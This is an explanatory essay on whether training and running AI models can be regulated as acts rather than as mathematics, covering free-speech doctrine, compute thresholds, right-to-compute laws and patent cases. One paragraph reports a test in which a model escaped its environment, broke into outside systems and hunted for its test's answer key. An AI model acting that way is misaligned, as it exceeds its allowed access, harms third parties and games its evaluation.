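# Whether law can treat training and running AI systems as acts rather than as mathematics

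## How a model is trained and run, and what law means by an act

An artificial intelligence model is a large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Some opponents of AI regulation argue that a model is only mathematics, and that restricting it restricts thought or speech. Their critics reply that people train and run models on machines that somebody owns, and that law can govern this as it governs other things people do.

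Two uses come up constantly in the argument. One is mass persuasion, in which a model writes to very many people to change what they believe or how they vote. The other is autonomous cyber operations, in which a model breaks into computers without a person directing each step. The dispute is sharpest in the United States because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech against the government.

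### From code to agent

The word "model" refers to different things at different stages, and people who disagree about a model's legal status often have different ones in mind. This section therefore follows a single language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, from start to finish. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the core task as predicting the next word in a sequence, an idea that is decades old, and distinguishes the model from the products that companies build on it.

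Before training, engineers at the company developing the model write code that specifies its architecture, such as the number of layers, and how it will be trained. They also collect data, much of it from public websites. The code and data are text files that a person could open and read. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random, so the model can't do anything useful yet.

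Then comes the training run, the process that adjusts the weights on a particular set of chips over a particular period. The program takes a passage from the data and has the model assign a probability to every possible next word. It compares the result with the word that really comes next. If the model gave that word a probability $p$, a common measure of the error is $L = -\ln p$: about 3.9 when $p$ is 0.02, and about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5. The program then works out how the error would change if each weight $w$ were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

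$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over all the data, usually handling many passages at once. The developer then trains the model further on answers that people have written or graded, and on tasks where success earns a numerical reward.

All of this is arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have fractional parts. Some laws impose duties when the total exceeds a threshold. Physical machines do this arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes large-scale training as work for thousands of specialised chips in a cluster that operates as a single system, typically inside a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.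 The developer's staff start the run and can stop it. Google, Meta and Amazon are big enough to own their chips, but most developers rent them from a cloud company, so often one firm decides what to compute and another supplies the machines.

A training run produces a file of weights, which together with the architecture make up the working model. The weights do nothing while they sit on a disk. The developer may keep the file private or publish it, and once it is public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Sastry and colleagues point out that trained models are easy to share and that one person's copy doesn't reduce what is available to others, which is not true of chips. Someone who says that a model is just numbers is describing this file accurately.

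Running the model is called inference. A server loads the weights, takes a user's input, calculates a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. This is again a running process, and it produces new text on somebody's screen. The developer or a cloud company operates the servers, a business may have built the app around the model and set the rules for access, and the user writes the request. Deployment means making a model available for use in this way, whether to the public or only to the developer's own staff. One training run takes far more computation than one inference, but Sastry and colleagues reported that inference already took up most AI computing power by 2024, because so many people were using the models.

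A chatbot changes a reader's mind through words that the reader understands and believes. This makes persuasion the harder of the two leading examples for anyone who wants to call running a model an act.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Suppose a model outputs a command to list the files on a server. In a chatbot, that command is text for the user to read. In an agent, a surrounding program executes the command and feeds the result back to the model as its next input, repeating this until the task is finished. The model does the same kind of calculation in both cases, and the difference is what people have connected it to. Someone built the agent's loop, someone gave it internet access or passwords, and someone set the task, but none of them needs to approve the individual steps.

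Running a model can change a stranger's computer. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, recounts a case from OpenAI's internal testing of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced. The model exploited a flaw to get out of its test environment, obtained internet access and broke into other organisations' systems, looking for the answer key to the test on which it was being scored. Tone, who writes for FIRE, a free-speech group, argues at length that most chatbot answers deserve the same protection as books, but concedes that this break-in is a matter for ordinary liability law because it directly affected other people's property.

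Either example could involve a chatbot or an agent, though. An agent with social media accounts can post its own messages to thousands of people, and a chatbot can explain a break-in to a person who then carries it out.

### Acts and mental states

In criminal law an act is something a person physically does, or in some cases fails to do despite a legal duty. A man who wishes his neighbour's window broken commits no crime unless he acts on the wish, for example by throwing a stone at it. Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea* that a crime generally requires both a forbidden act and a mental element that justifies punishment.

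The US Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the usual mental states with a customer holding a drinking glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant. A customer who throws the glass at a rival team's fan, hoping to hit him, acts purposefully. One who drops it over the side, practically certain that it will hit somebody but not aiming to, acts knowingly. One who stands it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will be knocked off, acts recklessly. A customer is negligent if the danger never occurs to them but would have occurred to a reasonable person. These definitions come from the influential Model Penal Code. Federal statutes have no uniform set of definitions, so each offence has to be read individually.

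In the two ledge cases, the customer has finished acting before someone else's elbow causes the harm. A company that releases an agent is in a somewhat similar position, except that what happens next depends on the agent's outputs and on the people who use it.

For a limited group of offences, known as strict liability offences, the defendant's mental state is irrelevant. These generally concern things such as explosives and toxic substances, which are dangerous enough that anyone handling them should expect regulation. A related technique, the precursor rule, forbids a dangerous step or requires a licence for it before anyone has been hurt, as with a ban on storing dynamite in a flat.

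### Conduct and speech

American courts give the government far more room to regulate conduct than speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a law that mainly restricts non-expressive conduct may not raise a First Amendment question at all. Speech legally includes writing, photographs, video and video games, as well as making and distributing them.

The same statute can be applied to conduct or to speech. A person can disturb the peace by brawling at a council meeting, which is conduct. California charged Paul Cohen with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor. He had only displayed words, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish him for them.

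The Supreme Court returned to the Cohen case in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose only method was conversation, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado replied that it was regulating a treatment, and lower courts agreed that this was professional conduct. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight to one. The majority wrote that "the First Amendment is no word game" and asked whether the law regulated speech in the case at hand, whatever the government called it and whatever else the law covered. The Court sent the case back for more rigorous scrutiny.

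If an AI statute in practice punishes someone for what a text conveys, a court will probably treat it as a law about speech, even if the legislature describes the regulated conduct as "operation" or "deployment".

Lawyers call acts that carry a message expressive conduct, and the standard example is burning a flag in protest. Such acts get some protection, but a government may still restrict them for reasons unrelated to the message. The opinion in *Chiles* gives the example of a ban on outdoor fires, which would apply to the flag-burner along with everyone else and would not have to meet the strictest test. The opinion also recognises that the strictest test does not apply where the words are bound up with separate unlawful conduct, as when someone offers contraband for sale.

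How closely a court examines a law depends on which of these situations it finds. A concert in a public park can illustrate the three main levels of scrutiny.

| Level | When it usually applies | What the law needs | Concert example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct and raises no real speech question | A rational connection to a legitimate government interest | The stage must be strong enough to hold the band |
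| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content, or regulates advertising | An important interest, and a burden not substantially broader than necessary | The music must stay below a set volume |
| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech by its subject or message | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive means of serving it | The band may not play songs about the war |

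Governments rarely win under strict scrutiny. A rule against only those songs that *oppose* the war would be even harder to defend because it takes a side, and courts sometimes strike down such rules without applying the test. Under the two stricter levels, the government also has to show that the harm is real. The Congressional Research Service notes that for a preventive restriction on speech, this means showing a serious problem that the measure will materially help to solve. That could be difficult for a rule about large-scale AI-driven persuasion, which nobody has yet seen succeed. The government would not have to show any of this if the rule turns out to regulate only conduct.

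### The O'Brien test

The test for laws that catch expressive conduct comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft registration card before a sizable crowd, hoping to win others over to his antiwar beliefs. A statute made it a crime to knowingly destroy or mutilate such a card, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the statute because it passed four requirements:

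1. The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule. Congress has broad power to raise armies.
2. The rule must further an important or substantial interest. The cards proved that a man had registered, helped him and his draft board to communicate, and reminded him to report a change of address.
3. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. The draft system suffered from the loss of a card whatever its owner meant by burning it.
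4. The restriction on speech must be no greater than the interest requires. The Court found the provision narrow and precisely drawn.

The fourth requirement is now less strict than it sounds. O'Brien's test is now a form of intermediate scrutiny, under which the government need not choose the least restrictive rule available.

The third condition causes most of the difficulty. The appeals court had thought that Congress was singling out protesters by banning the destruction of draft cards, since another rule already required men to keep their cards with them. The Supreme Court answered that the two rules served overlapping but different interests, and that it would not strike down an otherwise valid statute because of Congress's motives. A legislature therefore has some freedom in its motives for passing a law, but the law must still serve an interest other than silencing a message. Preventing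 computer break-ins easily meets that condition, but preventing people from being talked into things may not.

A separate difficulty arises with prior restraints, which forbid expression before it takes place or require the speaker to get permission first. If a town requires residents to show their newsletters to a clerk before printing them, that is a prior restraint, whereas a libel judgment after publication is not. Courts start from a heavy presumption against such rules, which resemble the licensing of printers in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England. But governments also license businesses and professions for health and safety, which does not always raise the same fear of censorship. A requirement to get approval before releasing a model could resemble either kind of licensing, depending on whether the release counts as speech.

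### Four positions

There are four positions in this debate. The first is that a model is mathematics, so a law against building or running one is a law against calculation and, in the end, against thought. The second is that training a model on a large cluster and running it are acts, which law can govern as it governs other hazardous activities. The third is that code, weights or outputs are protected speech, so restrictions on them must survive First Amendment scrutiny. The fourth is that the law should leave the making of models alone and deal with the people who use them to cause harm.

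## The case that AI law restricts mathematics

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known statement of the view that AI law restricts mathematics in March 2024: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." The year before, he had called regulation of AI, with "math" added in brackets, "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, reports both remarks and notes that Andreessen's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

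His partner Ben Horowitz criticized a specific threshold for regulating AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety duties at the same threshold if the training also cost more than $100 million. Horowitz asked on a podcast "what if that's the size of the model you need" to cure cancer, and objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". The Associated Press' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) quotes both remarks, but mistakenly describes the threshold as a rate per second rather than a total for the whole training run.

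People who don't run venture funds also make this argument. Bianca Wylie, a Canadian critic of technology policy, told the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons that AI comes down to statistics and pattern matching. "We didn't regulate mathematics," she said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She added that legislators hadn't regulated statistics or databases either, and that she didn't think the software industry had done badly without general regulation. The blogger guillermopower put it more bluntly in *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics* (2026), writing, "Mathematics cannot be restricted. A file on the internet cannot be unshared."

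In its strongest form, the argument is that a training run consists of additions and multiplications, none of them dangerous, using techniques from published papers. The same amount of arithmetic could produce a model that designs drugs or one that breaks into hospital computer systems, and nobody can tell which from the count. A government that requires permission for training runs above some count is therefore restricting a general-purpose activity before anyone has misused it, and it can lower the threshold later.

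Supporters of regulation mostly accept that AI systems are mathematics. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and campaigned for SB 1047, told the Associated Press that these systems are mostly "just multiplying big tables of numbers together". Supporters and opponents disagree about what follows from this. The slogan that AI law restricts mathematics combines four claims: that mathematics is not the kind of thing law governs, that nobody can withdraw published knowledge, that a limit on operations is a limit on calculation in general, and that such limits discourage research.

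### Whether law governs mathematics

No statute can change a theorem or stop someone from thinking about one, but the law regulates many things that people do by calculating. For example, a pirated film is a very long number. A program that guesses passwords does only arithmetic and comparison, and running it against a stranger's bank account is a crime.

Wylie's list has the same weakness. Since 2000, Canada has had a federal privacy law that limits what companies may do with the personal information in their databases. Her argument still holds because she wrote "general", and Canada has no law of databases as such. But it then supports writing rules for particular uses, which is a much more modest claim than that law can't regulate the subject.

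Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, answered Andreessen at a San Francisco conference in November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, pointing out that a neuron fires and sums up calculations. He said that by Andreessen's reasoning, nobody should be afraid of Hitler either. The logic works because if everything is mathematics, including the people whom law governs, then calling something mathematics can't show that it is harmless or beyond regulation.

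The reply doesn't show that AI is dangerous, though. Amodei said at the same event that the models of the day were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. Break-ins like the one during OpenAI's tests have since made that judgement out of date. The comparison also doesn't establish where a legislature should step in. The law mostly ignores people's brains and deals with what they do.

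A former regulatory lawyer had already taken up this point during the fight over SB 1047, in Good Science's *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*. The lawyer concedes that "just math" does not mean harmless, but argues that the law should treat models as it treats minds. Governments have criminal, securities and environmental laws, which apply at the level where harm can occur, but no "National Synapse Committee". By analogy, the lawyer argues, they should prosecute fraud and leave matrix multiplication alone.

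This is the best version of the claim, and it is far from Andreessen's, but it proves less than it seems to. The law sometimes inspects a human ability before any harm occurs. A pilot, for example, has to pass exams and a medical before carrying passengers. The same essay calls the federal rule against possessing listed pathogens and toxins "targeted at the right level", and that rule also applies before anyone is hurt. The lawyer adds that no one knows how to regulate linear algebra or GPUs, the chips used for training. That is fair for linear algebra, but GPUs are manufactured goods, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones since 2022.

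### Whether anyone can recall published knowledge

Opponents of regulation have a stronger argument about enforcement. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread to machines that no court will find. guillermopower compares this with designs for 3D-printed guns and quotes a 2013 memo from US security officials, who expected the files to be as hard to control as pirated music. The officials wrote that a legal ban "may deter, but cannot completely prevent" production.

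However, most criminal law deters crime without preventing it completely. The difficulty also applies only to what is already public. The weights of the strongest American models are private, so the fact that a published file can't be recalled is, if anything, a reason to make rules before publication.

The essay's main example is a US government order of June 12, 2026, requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut both models off worldwide. Sixteen days later the Chinese company Zhipu reported that its newest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs. guillermopower concludes that the ban removed the capability only from defenders who obey the law.

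Some of that conclusion holds. A government acting alone can't reach a laboratory in another country, and security teams lost a useful tool. But the order did stop people around the world from using the two models within a day or so, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can restrict such things. Zhipu also needed more than mathematics to get its result. It needed its own model, which required chips and a training run. The sixteen days measure only the gap between an order and an announcement, so they don't show how long a rival starting from scratch would take to catch up.

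Andreessen has described officials who did want to suppress knowledge. In a July 2024 podcast, he said that he and Horowitz had warned the Biden administration that regulating the technology instead of its applications might mean banning kinds of higher mathematics. According to Fortune, he then gave the officials' response, which he called "verbatim". By his account, they said that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that "we will classify any area of math" that seemed to be "leading in a bad direction".

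This is only Andreessen's account. Fortune's article names no official and includes no reply from the White House. The two investors told the story while explaining why they were endorsing Donald Trump.

If an official did make the remark, it was alarming and rather foolish. Congress made some nuclear weapons information secret through the Atomic Energy Act, but universities kept teaching nuclear physics. Linear algebra, the example that worried Andreessen, is in thousands of undergraduate textbooks, and no one could make it a state secret. The slogan would accurately describe a law that tried to do so, but Biden's order required reports from large developers, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

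### Whether a limit on operations limits calculation

The rule's threshold of 10^26 operations is too high to affect anyone doing calculations in the ordinary sense. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would take $10^{26}/10^{12} = 10^{14}$ seconds, or about three million years, to reach it. Good Science mentions a 2024 version of Meta's Llama model that was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations on more than 16,000 specialised chips, which is less than half the threshold.

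The wording of SB 1047 was narrower still. It covered "an artificial intelligence model trained using" that much computation, so a weather service could have run a simulation with ten times as much and had no duties under the bill. A developer that crossed the threshold took on duties but could carry on, so the bill did not cap computation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, told Andreessen Horowitz that the number was "a clear way to exclude" models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm. By his account, its main purpose was to show people that they could ignore the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

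Critics also object that these numbers are a poor measure of danger. The Good Science essay likens using them to policing wire fraud by an office building's electricity use. This criticism may well be right, but it doesn't show that the rules prohibit arithmetic.

A newer proposal comes much closer to what Horowitz described. In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. It targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The act would limit how much of a certain kind of calculation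 a company may do, but only for one purpose at five companies, which could still use the rest of their chips for something else.

### Whether the limits chill research

This claim is about consequences, so it could be true even if the other three were false. Horowitz's cancer model is hypothetical, and SB 1047 would have allowed a developer to train it after meeting the safety duties. His wider worry is about cost. He thinks lawmakers picture a few giant companies that can jump through "flaming hoops" and forget about start-ups. Andreessen likewise accused the Biden administration of setting up "an OPEC of AI". These are serious objections to a badly designed rule, but a small drug company or airline could make the same objections to rules in its own industry.

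Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes technological freedom, imagine a family that needs special approval to run its home server. They admit that SB 1047's thresholds were meant only for the largest developers, but say the precedent was dangerous. Their fear has some basis, because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number of operations will catch smaller organisations over time. SB 1047 guarded against this by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a university that could reach 10^26 operations for less would have stayed outside the law. Biden's order had no such condition. Both measures treated the number of operations as adjustable, so regulators could raise it to keep up with cheaper computing, but could also lower it if they were zealous.

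The best evidence of harm comes from the June 2026 order, which barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. According to guillermopower, more than 100 cybersecurity executives signed a letter saying the order deprived defenders of access without good reason. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not depend on a count of operations, so it lends little support to the complaint about thresholds in particular.

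How much a chilling effect on research matters in law depends on whether the research counts as conduct or speech. Biologists who need permission to keep a dangerous virus lose time and presumably abandon some projects, and legislatures accept this. Lost AI research is likewise something for legislatures to weigh if training a model is conduct, but if training is speech, the loss becomes a constitutional objection and the government has to justify the restriction in court.

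### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to give computing the stronger protection by statute, without waiting for a court to decide. Montana was the first state to succeed. Governor Greg Gianforte signed its act on April 16, 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Schmauch gives "Computation is speech" as the reasoning behind the act in *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, a release from the state's Senate Republicans.

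The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes and that infringe their rights to property and free expression. Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is in effect strict scrutiny. Computational resources include hardware, algorithms, machine learning and any analogue tool that helps with computation, probably including slide rules.

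The act lists four interests that count as compelling, and says that others may:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under an AI system's control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise

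An earlier draft in the Montana Legislature recognised only public health or safety interests, so the final version gives the government more leeway. The act also requires less of companies than the sponsor's original bill, which would have required a means of shutting down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The enacted version requires a written policy instead. The act does not change intellectual property law or override federal law.

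Suppose Montana required a permit for training runs above 10^26 operations. The act's definition of government action includes permits, so a developer could challenge the rule. The state might say it wanted to prevent autonomous attacks on the power grid. That interest isn't on the list, but a court would very likely accept it as compelling. The state would have more trouble showing that no less restrictive measure, such as punishing the attackers or making the grid more secure, would be enough. A rule against AI-driven persuasion would be easier to defend if it covered only fraud. If it also covered honest arguments, the state would need a compelling interest other than preventing fraud.

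It is unclear whether any court has applied this test, and two phrases in it are open to dispute. If "lawful purposes" is read literally, a new statute could avoid the test by making a purpose unlawful, and the act would then have little effect. The reference to infringing property and free expression can be read in two ways. The legislature's findings suggest that every restriction on computing touches those rights, but the operative section, Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), could mean that a challenger must first prove the infringement. That would reopen in a Montana court the argument over whether computation is speech.

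An ordinary statute also offers limited protection, because a later legislature can repeal it or write an exception into the next AI law. New Hampshire legislators tried to avoid this in 2025 by proposing an amendment to the state constitution, but the state House killed it. A statutory version passed the House in March 2026 after a committee backed it 15–0. The Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the docket, the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and it did not become law.

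Other states have been slow to follow. Most of their bills draw on a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators, according to the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Virginia's bill as dead. South Carolina's was still in committee in March 2026.

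The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* had got further. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bill would explicitly protect developing and deploying AI systems, whereas Montana's act covers only owning and using. It would bind towns and state agencies, but its definition of an agency leaves out the General Assembly, so the legislature could still restrict computation.

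ALEC's *Communications and Technology* describes the purpose of these laws as moving the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. This change could be decisive for a small regulator with few technical staff, but it is much weaker than the slogan suggests, because a government that meets the burden may still restrict computation. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes the bills, compares the right to compute with smoking, which states ban indoors to protect other people. She says in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that there is no "absolute right to do anything".

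Meanwhile, states have become more willing to regulate data centres, where the calculation happens. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 28 state laws on data centres in roughly the first half of 2026. Many of them give states more control over how companies build and run the centres. Both Democratic-led and Republican-led legislatures passed new restrictions or requirements.

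## The case that a training run is an act

The argument that law can govern training starts from the difference between an algorithm and its execution. An algorithm is a procedure for solving a problem, such as the rule that moves each weight a small step to reduce the error. Executing it means having a machine carry out the steps. Sastry and colleagues make the same distinction between inputs to AI, with algorithms specifying the operations and computing power performing them.

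1. An algorithm is abstract. It has no location, never wears out, and any number of people can use it at once.
2. Executing it is an event, which happens on particular machines at a particular place and time, at somebody's expense, because somebody started it.
3. Law governs events that people bring about, including many that hurt nobody at the time, such as driving without a licence.
4. Describing an event mathematically doesn't exempt it from law.

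The fourth step is the easiest to accept, given the program that guesses bank passwords and Amodei's comparison with the brain. If all four steps hold, a legislature may regulate training runs when it has a good enough reason, but the steps don't show that it has one.

### A worked training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in Biden's order and in SB 1047. Assume that each chip completes $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The work then comes to

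$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours.}$$

A single chip would need about 7,900 years to complete the run, while a cluster of 50,000 chips would need about 1,390 hours, or 58 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 70 megawatts and the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the developer pays about $139 million.

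A data centre with 50,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 use as much as a medium or large town. Scher also points out that companies usually announce their big data centres with pride, but is much less sure that inspectors could find the small ones. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

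The figures depend on the assumptions. Chips five times as fast would finish in under 12 days, and half as many chips would take twice as long. In every case, people sign the power contract, start the job, and decide what to do when chips fail halfway through. The run could also be spread across two or three places, since chips in different buildings can work as a single system. That might raise a question about which country's law applies, but the run would still be an event.

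Thinking is also an event, which is a bigger problem for the argument. A person who works through a proof does so at a particular time and place, with a brain that uses about 20 watts. The first two steps apply to the proof as much as to the training run, so only the third can explain why law should govern one and leave the other alone. Law leaves thoughts alone because people are entitled to the privacy of their own minds, and because a thought affects nobody else until the thinker acts on it. The first reason is hard to extend to a 70-megawatt building that a company runs for profit. People also couldn't do the same work in their heads, since all eight billion people alive, performing one operation a second without sleeping, would need about 400 million years.

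### Formulas and processes in patent law

For well over a century, patent judges have had to distinguish formulas from their uses, because nobody can patent a formula but an inventor can often patent a process that uses one.

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a method of converting numbers from binary-coded decimal, which encodes each decimal digit separately, into ordinary binary. The number 53, for example, is 0101 0011 in binary-coded decimal and 110101 in ordinary binary. The applicants sought to patent any use of the method on a general-purpose computer. The Court rejected the claims because it saw no substantial practical use for the formula except on a computer, so a patent on running it would have amounted to "a patent on the algorithm itself".

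This decision seems to weaken the argument from execution. The applicants had claimed the running of the algorithm, and one of their claims even named a piece of hardware, yet the Court treated them as claiming the formula. The claims failed because they were so broad that they covered every execution of the algorithm, and whoever controls every execution controls the algorithm itself. By the same reasoning, a law against adjusting weights to reduce an error, at any scale and for any purpose, would in effect ban that piece of mathematics. But a rule limited to runs above $10^{26}$ operations would still let any student use the same formula on a laptop.

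The opinion also quotes an 1876 case about milling flour, which defined a process as "an act, or a series of acts" that changes some material. The Court relied on that definition again in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), a case about moulding rubber. Rubber cures properly only if the press opens at the right moment, which depends on the temperature inside the mould. Manufacturers already knew the relevant formula, the Arrhenius equation, which the Supreme Court gave as

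$$\ln v = CZ + x.$$

Here $v$ is the curing time, $Z$ is the temperature in the mould, and $C$ and $x$ are constants for the rubber compound and the mould. According to the applicants, James Diehr and Theodore Lutton, the industry couldn't measure the temperature precisely enough to use the equation well, so it estimated the curing time and often over- or undercured the rubber. Their process constantly measured the temperature, had a computer recalculate $v$ from each measurement, and opened the press when the elapsed time matched $v$.

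The Court held, by five votes to four, that the process was eligible for a patent, although it might still turn out not to be new. Diehr and Lutton wanted to stop others only from using the equation together with all the other steps in the process, so anyone could still use it in other ways. The majority warned that limiting a formula to one field, or adding a trivial step after the calculation, doesn't turn it into a patentable process. The dissenters thought the majority had misread the application.

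A training run has ordered steps like the rubber press, but its product is a file of numbers. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) dealt with training directly in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025). The AI company DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training a model on a second task without spoiling its performance on the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The method estimates how much each weight matters to the first task, then penalises changes to the weights that matter most. A simple version would minimise

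$$L = L_2 + \lambda \sum_i I_i (w_i - w_i^{*})^2,$$

where $L_2$ is the error on the second task, $w_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the first task, $I_i$ is that weight's importance, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

An appeals panel that included the head of the patent office, John Squires, accepted that DeepMind's claim contained a mathematical calculation. But it held that the claim as a whole was for an improvement in how the model operates. For example, one model could handle several tasks, so a company would need less storage. DeepMind still did not get its patent, because the panel left in place an earlier rejection for obviousness.

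The office has since given the decision more weight by designating it as precedential in November 2025 (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added the decision to the patent examiners' manual as an example of a technological improvement. Squires and his colleagues said they were motivated partly by concern that refusing patents to AI inventions as a class would threaten America's lead in the field. That is a reason of industrial policy, so the decision is weaker evidence about what training is than it first appears.

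American courts have been less generous. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that a company can't patent established machine learning methods merely by applying them to a new kind of data. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling that December (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, 2025). *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, describes a July 2026 case in which the Federal Circuit reached the same result on two patents for analysing photographs of teeth. The patent owner pointed out that its system had to train on more than 1,000 labelled images, but the court regarded that as an ordinary part of machine learning.

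In these two rulings, the court objected that the patent owners had added nothing new to machine learning. It did not rule out machine learning patents in general or address whether a health regulator may set rules for software that examines teeth. An opponent of regulation who cited the rulings as proof that training is only mathematics would be reading too much into them.

The clearest judicial statement of the difference between a model and running it is in the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The case concerned a system that uses a neural network, the type of model described so far, to recommend music and other media with a similar emotional effect. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such" from patent protection. The court held that a neural network is a program, and endorsed a patent official's description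 of it as "an abstract model" that applies mathematical operations to numbers. The type of machine makes no difference. According to the headnote in IPPT's *Artifical Neural Networks are “programs for computers* (2026), a network remains a program even if a manufacturer builds its weights permanently into a circuit.

The company still won its appeal. It had claimed a network running on physical hardware, and under the approach the court adopted from the European Patent Office, any hardware is enough to avoid the exclusion. The court called this a very low hurdle. It sent the application back to the patent office, which must identify the features that contribute to the invention's technical character and then decide whether the invention is new and inventive.

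So the two supreme courts give the computer very different weight. In *Benson*, an ordinary computer did not help the applicants, while under the UK court's approach any computer would have got them past the first stage. But neither court was deciding who may run a program. Patent judges worry that a private owner will monopolize a basic tool of science, and a safety law gives nobody a monopoly. The patent cases are good, if untidy, evidence against only one claim, that law can't tell a formula from its use.

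### Experiments with DNA

Biology has a closer precedent for regulating the act. A DNA sequence is information that anyone can write down, but a laboratory that makes or grows the molecule may first need permission. In the US, guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2024), the government's main funder of medical research, sort experiments by how much review they need before they start.

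| When the work may start | Example |
|---|---|
| After approval by the NIH and a local biosafety committee | Cloning the gene for a toxin that is lethal at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight |
| After approval by the local committee | Growing more than 10 litres of culture |
| As soon as the laboratory notifies the committee | Making up to two-thirds of the genome of a virus that infects animals or plants |
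| At once | Many experiments with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |

The toxin threshold is strict: for a 70-kilogram adult, 100 nanograms per kilogram is seven millionths of a gram.

The ten-litre rule, like a threshold on training computation, is based on a quantity that isn't dangerous in itself. But the guidelines also classify organisms by known hazards, which a biologist can look up before starting. Because an AI developer can't look up what a model will be able to do before training it, a rule for training runs has to rely more on quantity than the DNA rules do, and quantity is a cruder measure than known hazards.

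The guidelines also have less legal force than a statute. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) says that compliance is mandatory and that the scientist in charge of each laboratory is responsible for it. But according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the guidelines bind organisations that receive its support for this kind of research, including on projects that others fund. A company that receives no such support can comply voluntarily. The largest AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a government that wanted similar control over them would need to pass a law.

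### The Atomic Energy Act

The US Atomic Energy Act has separate rules for machinery and knowledge. It requires a company to get a licence before operating a commercial reactor, but a student needs no permission to learn the equations that describe the reactor.

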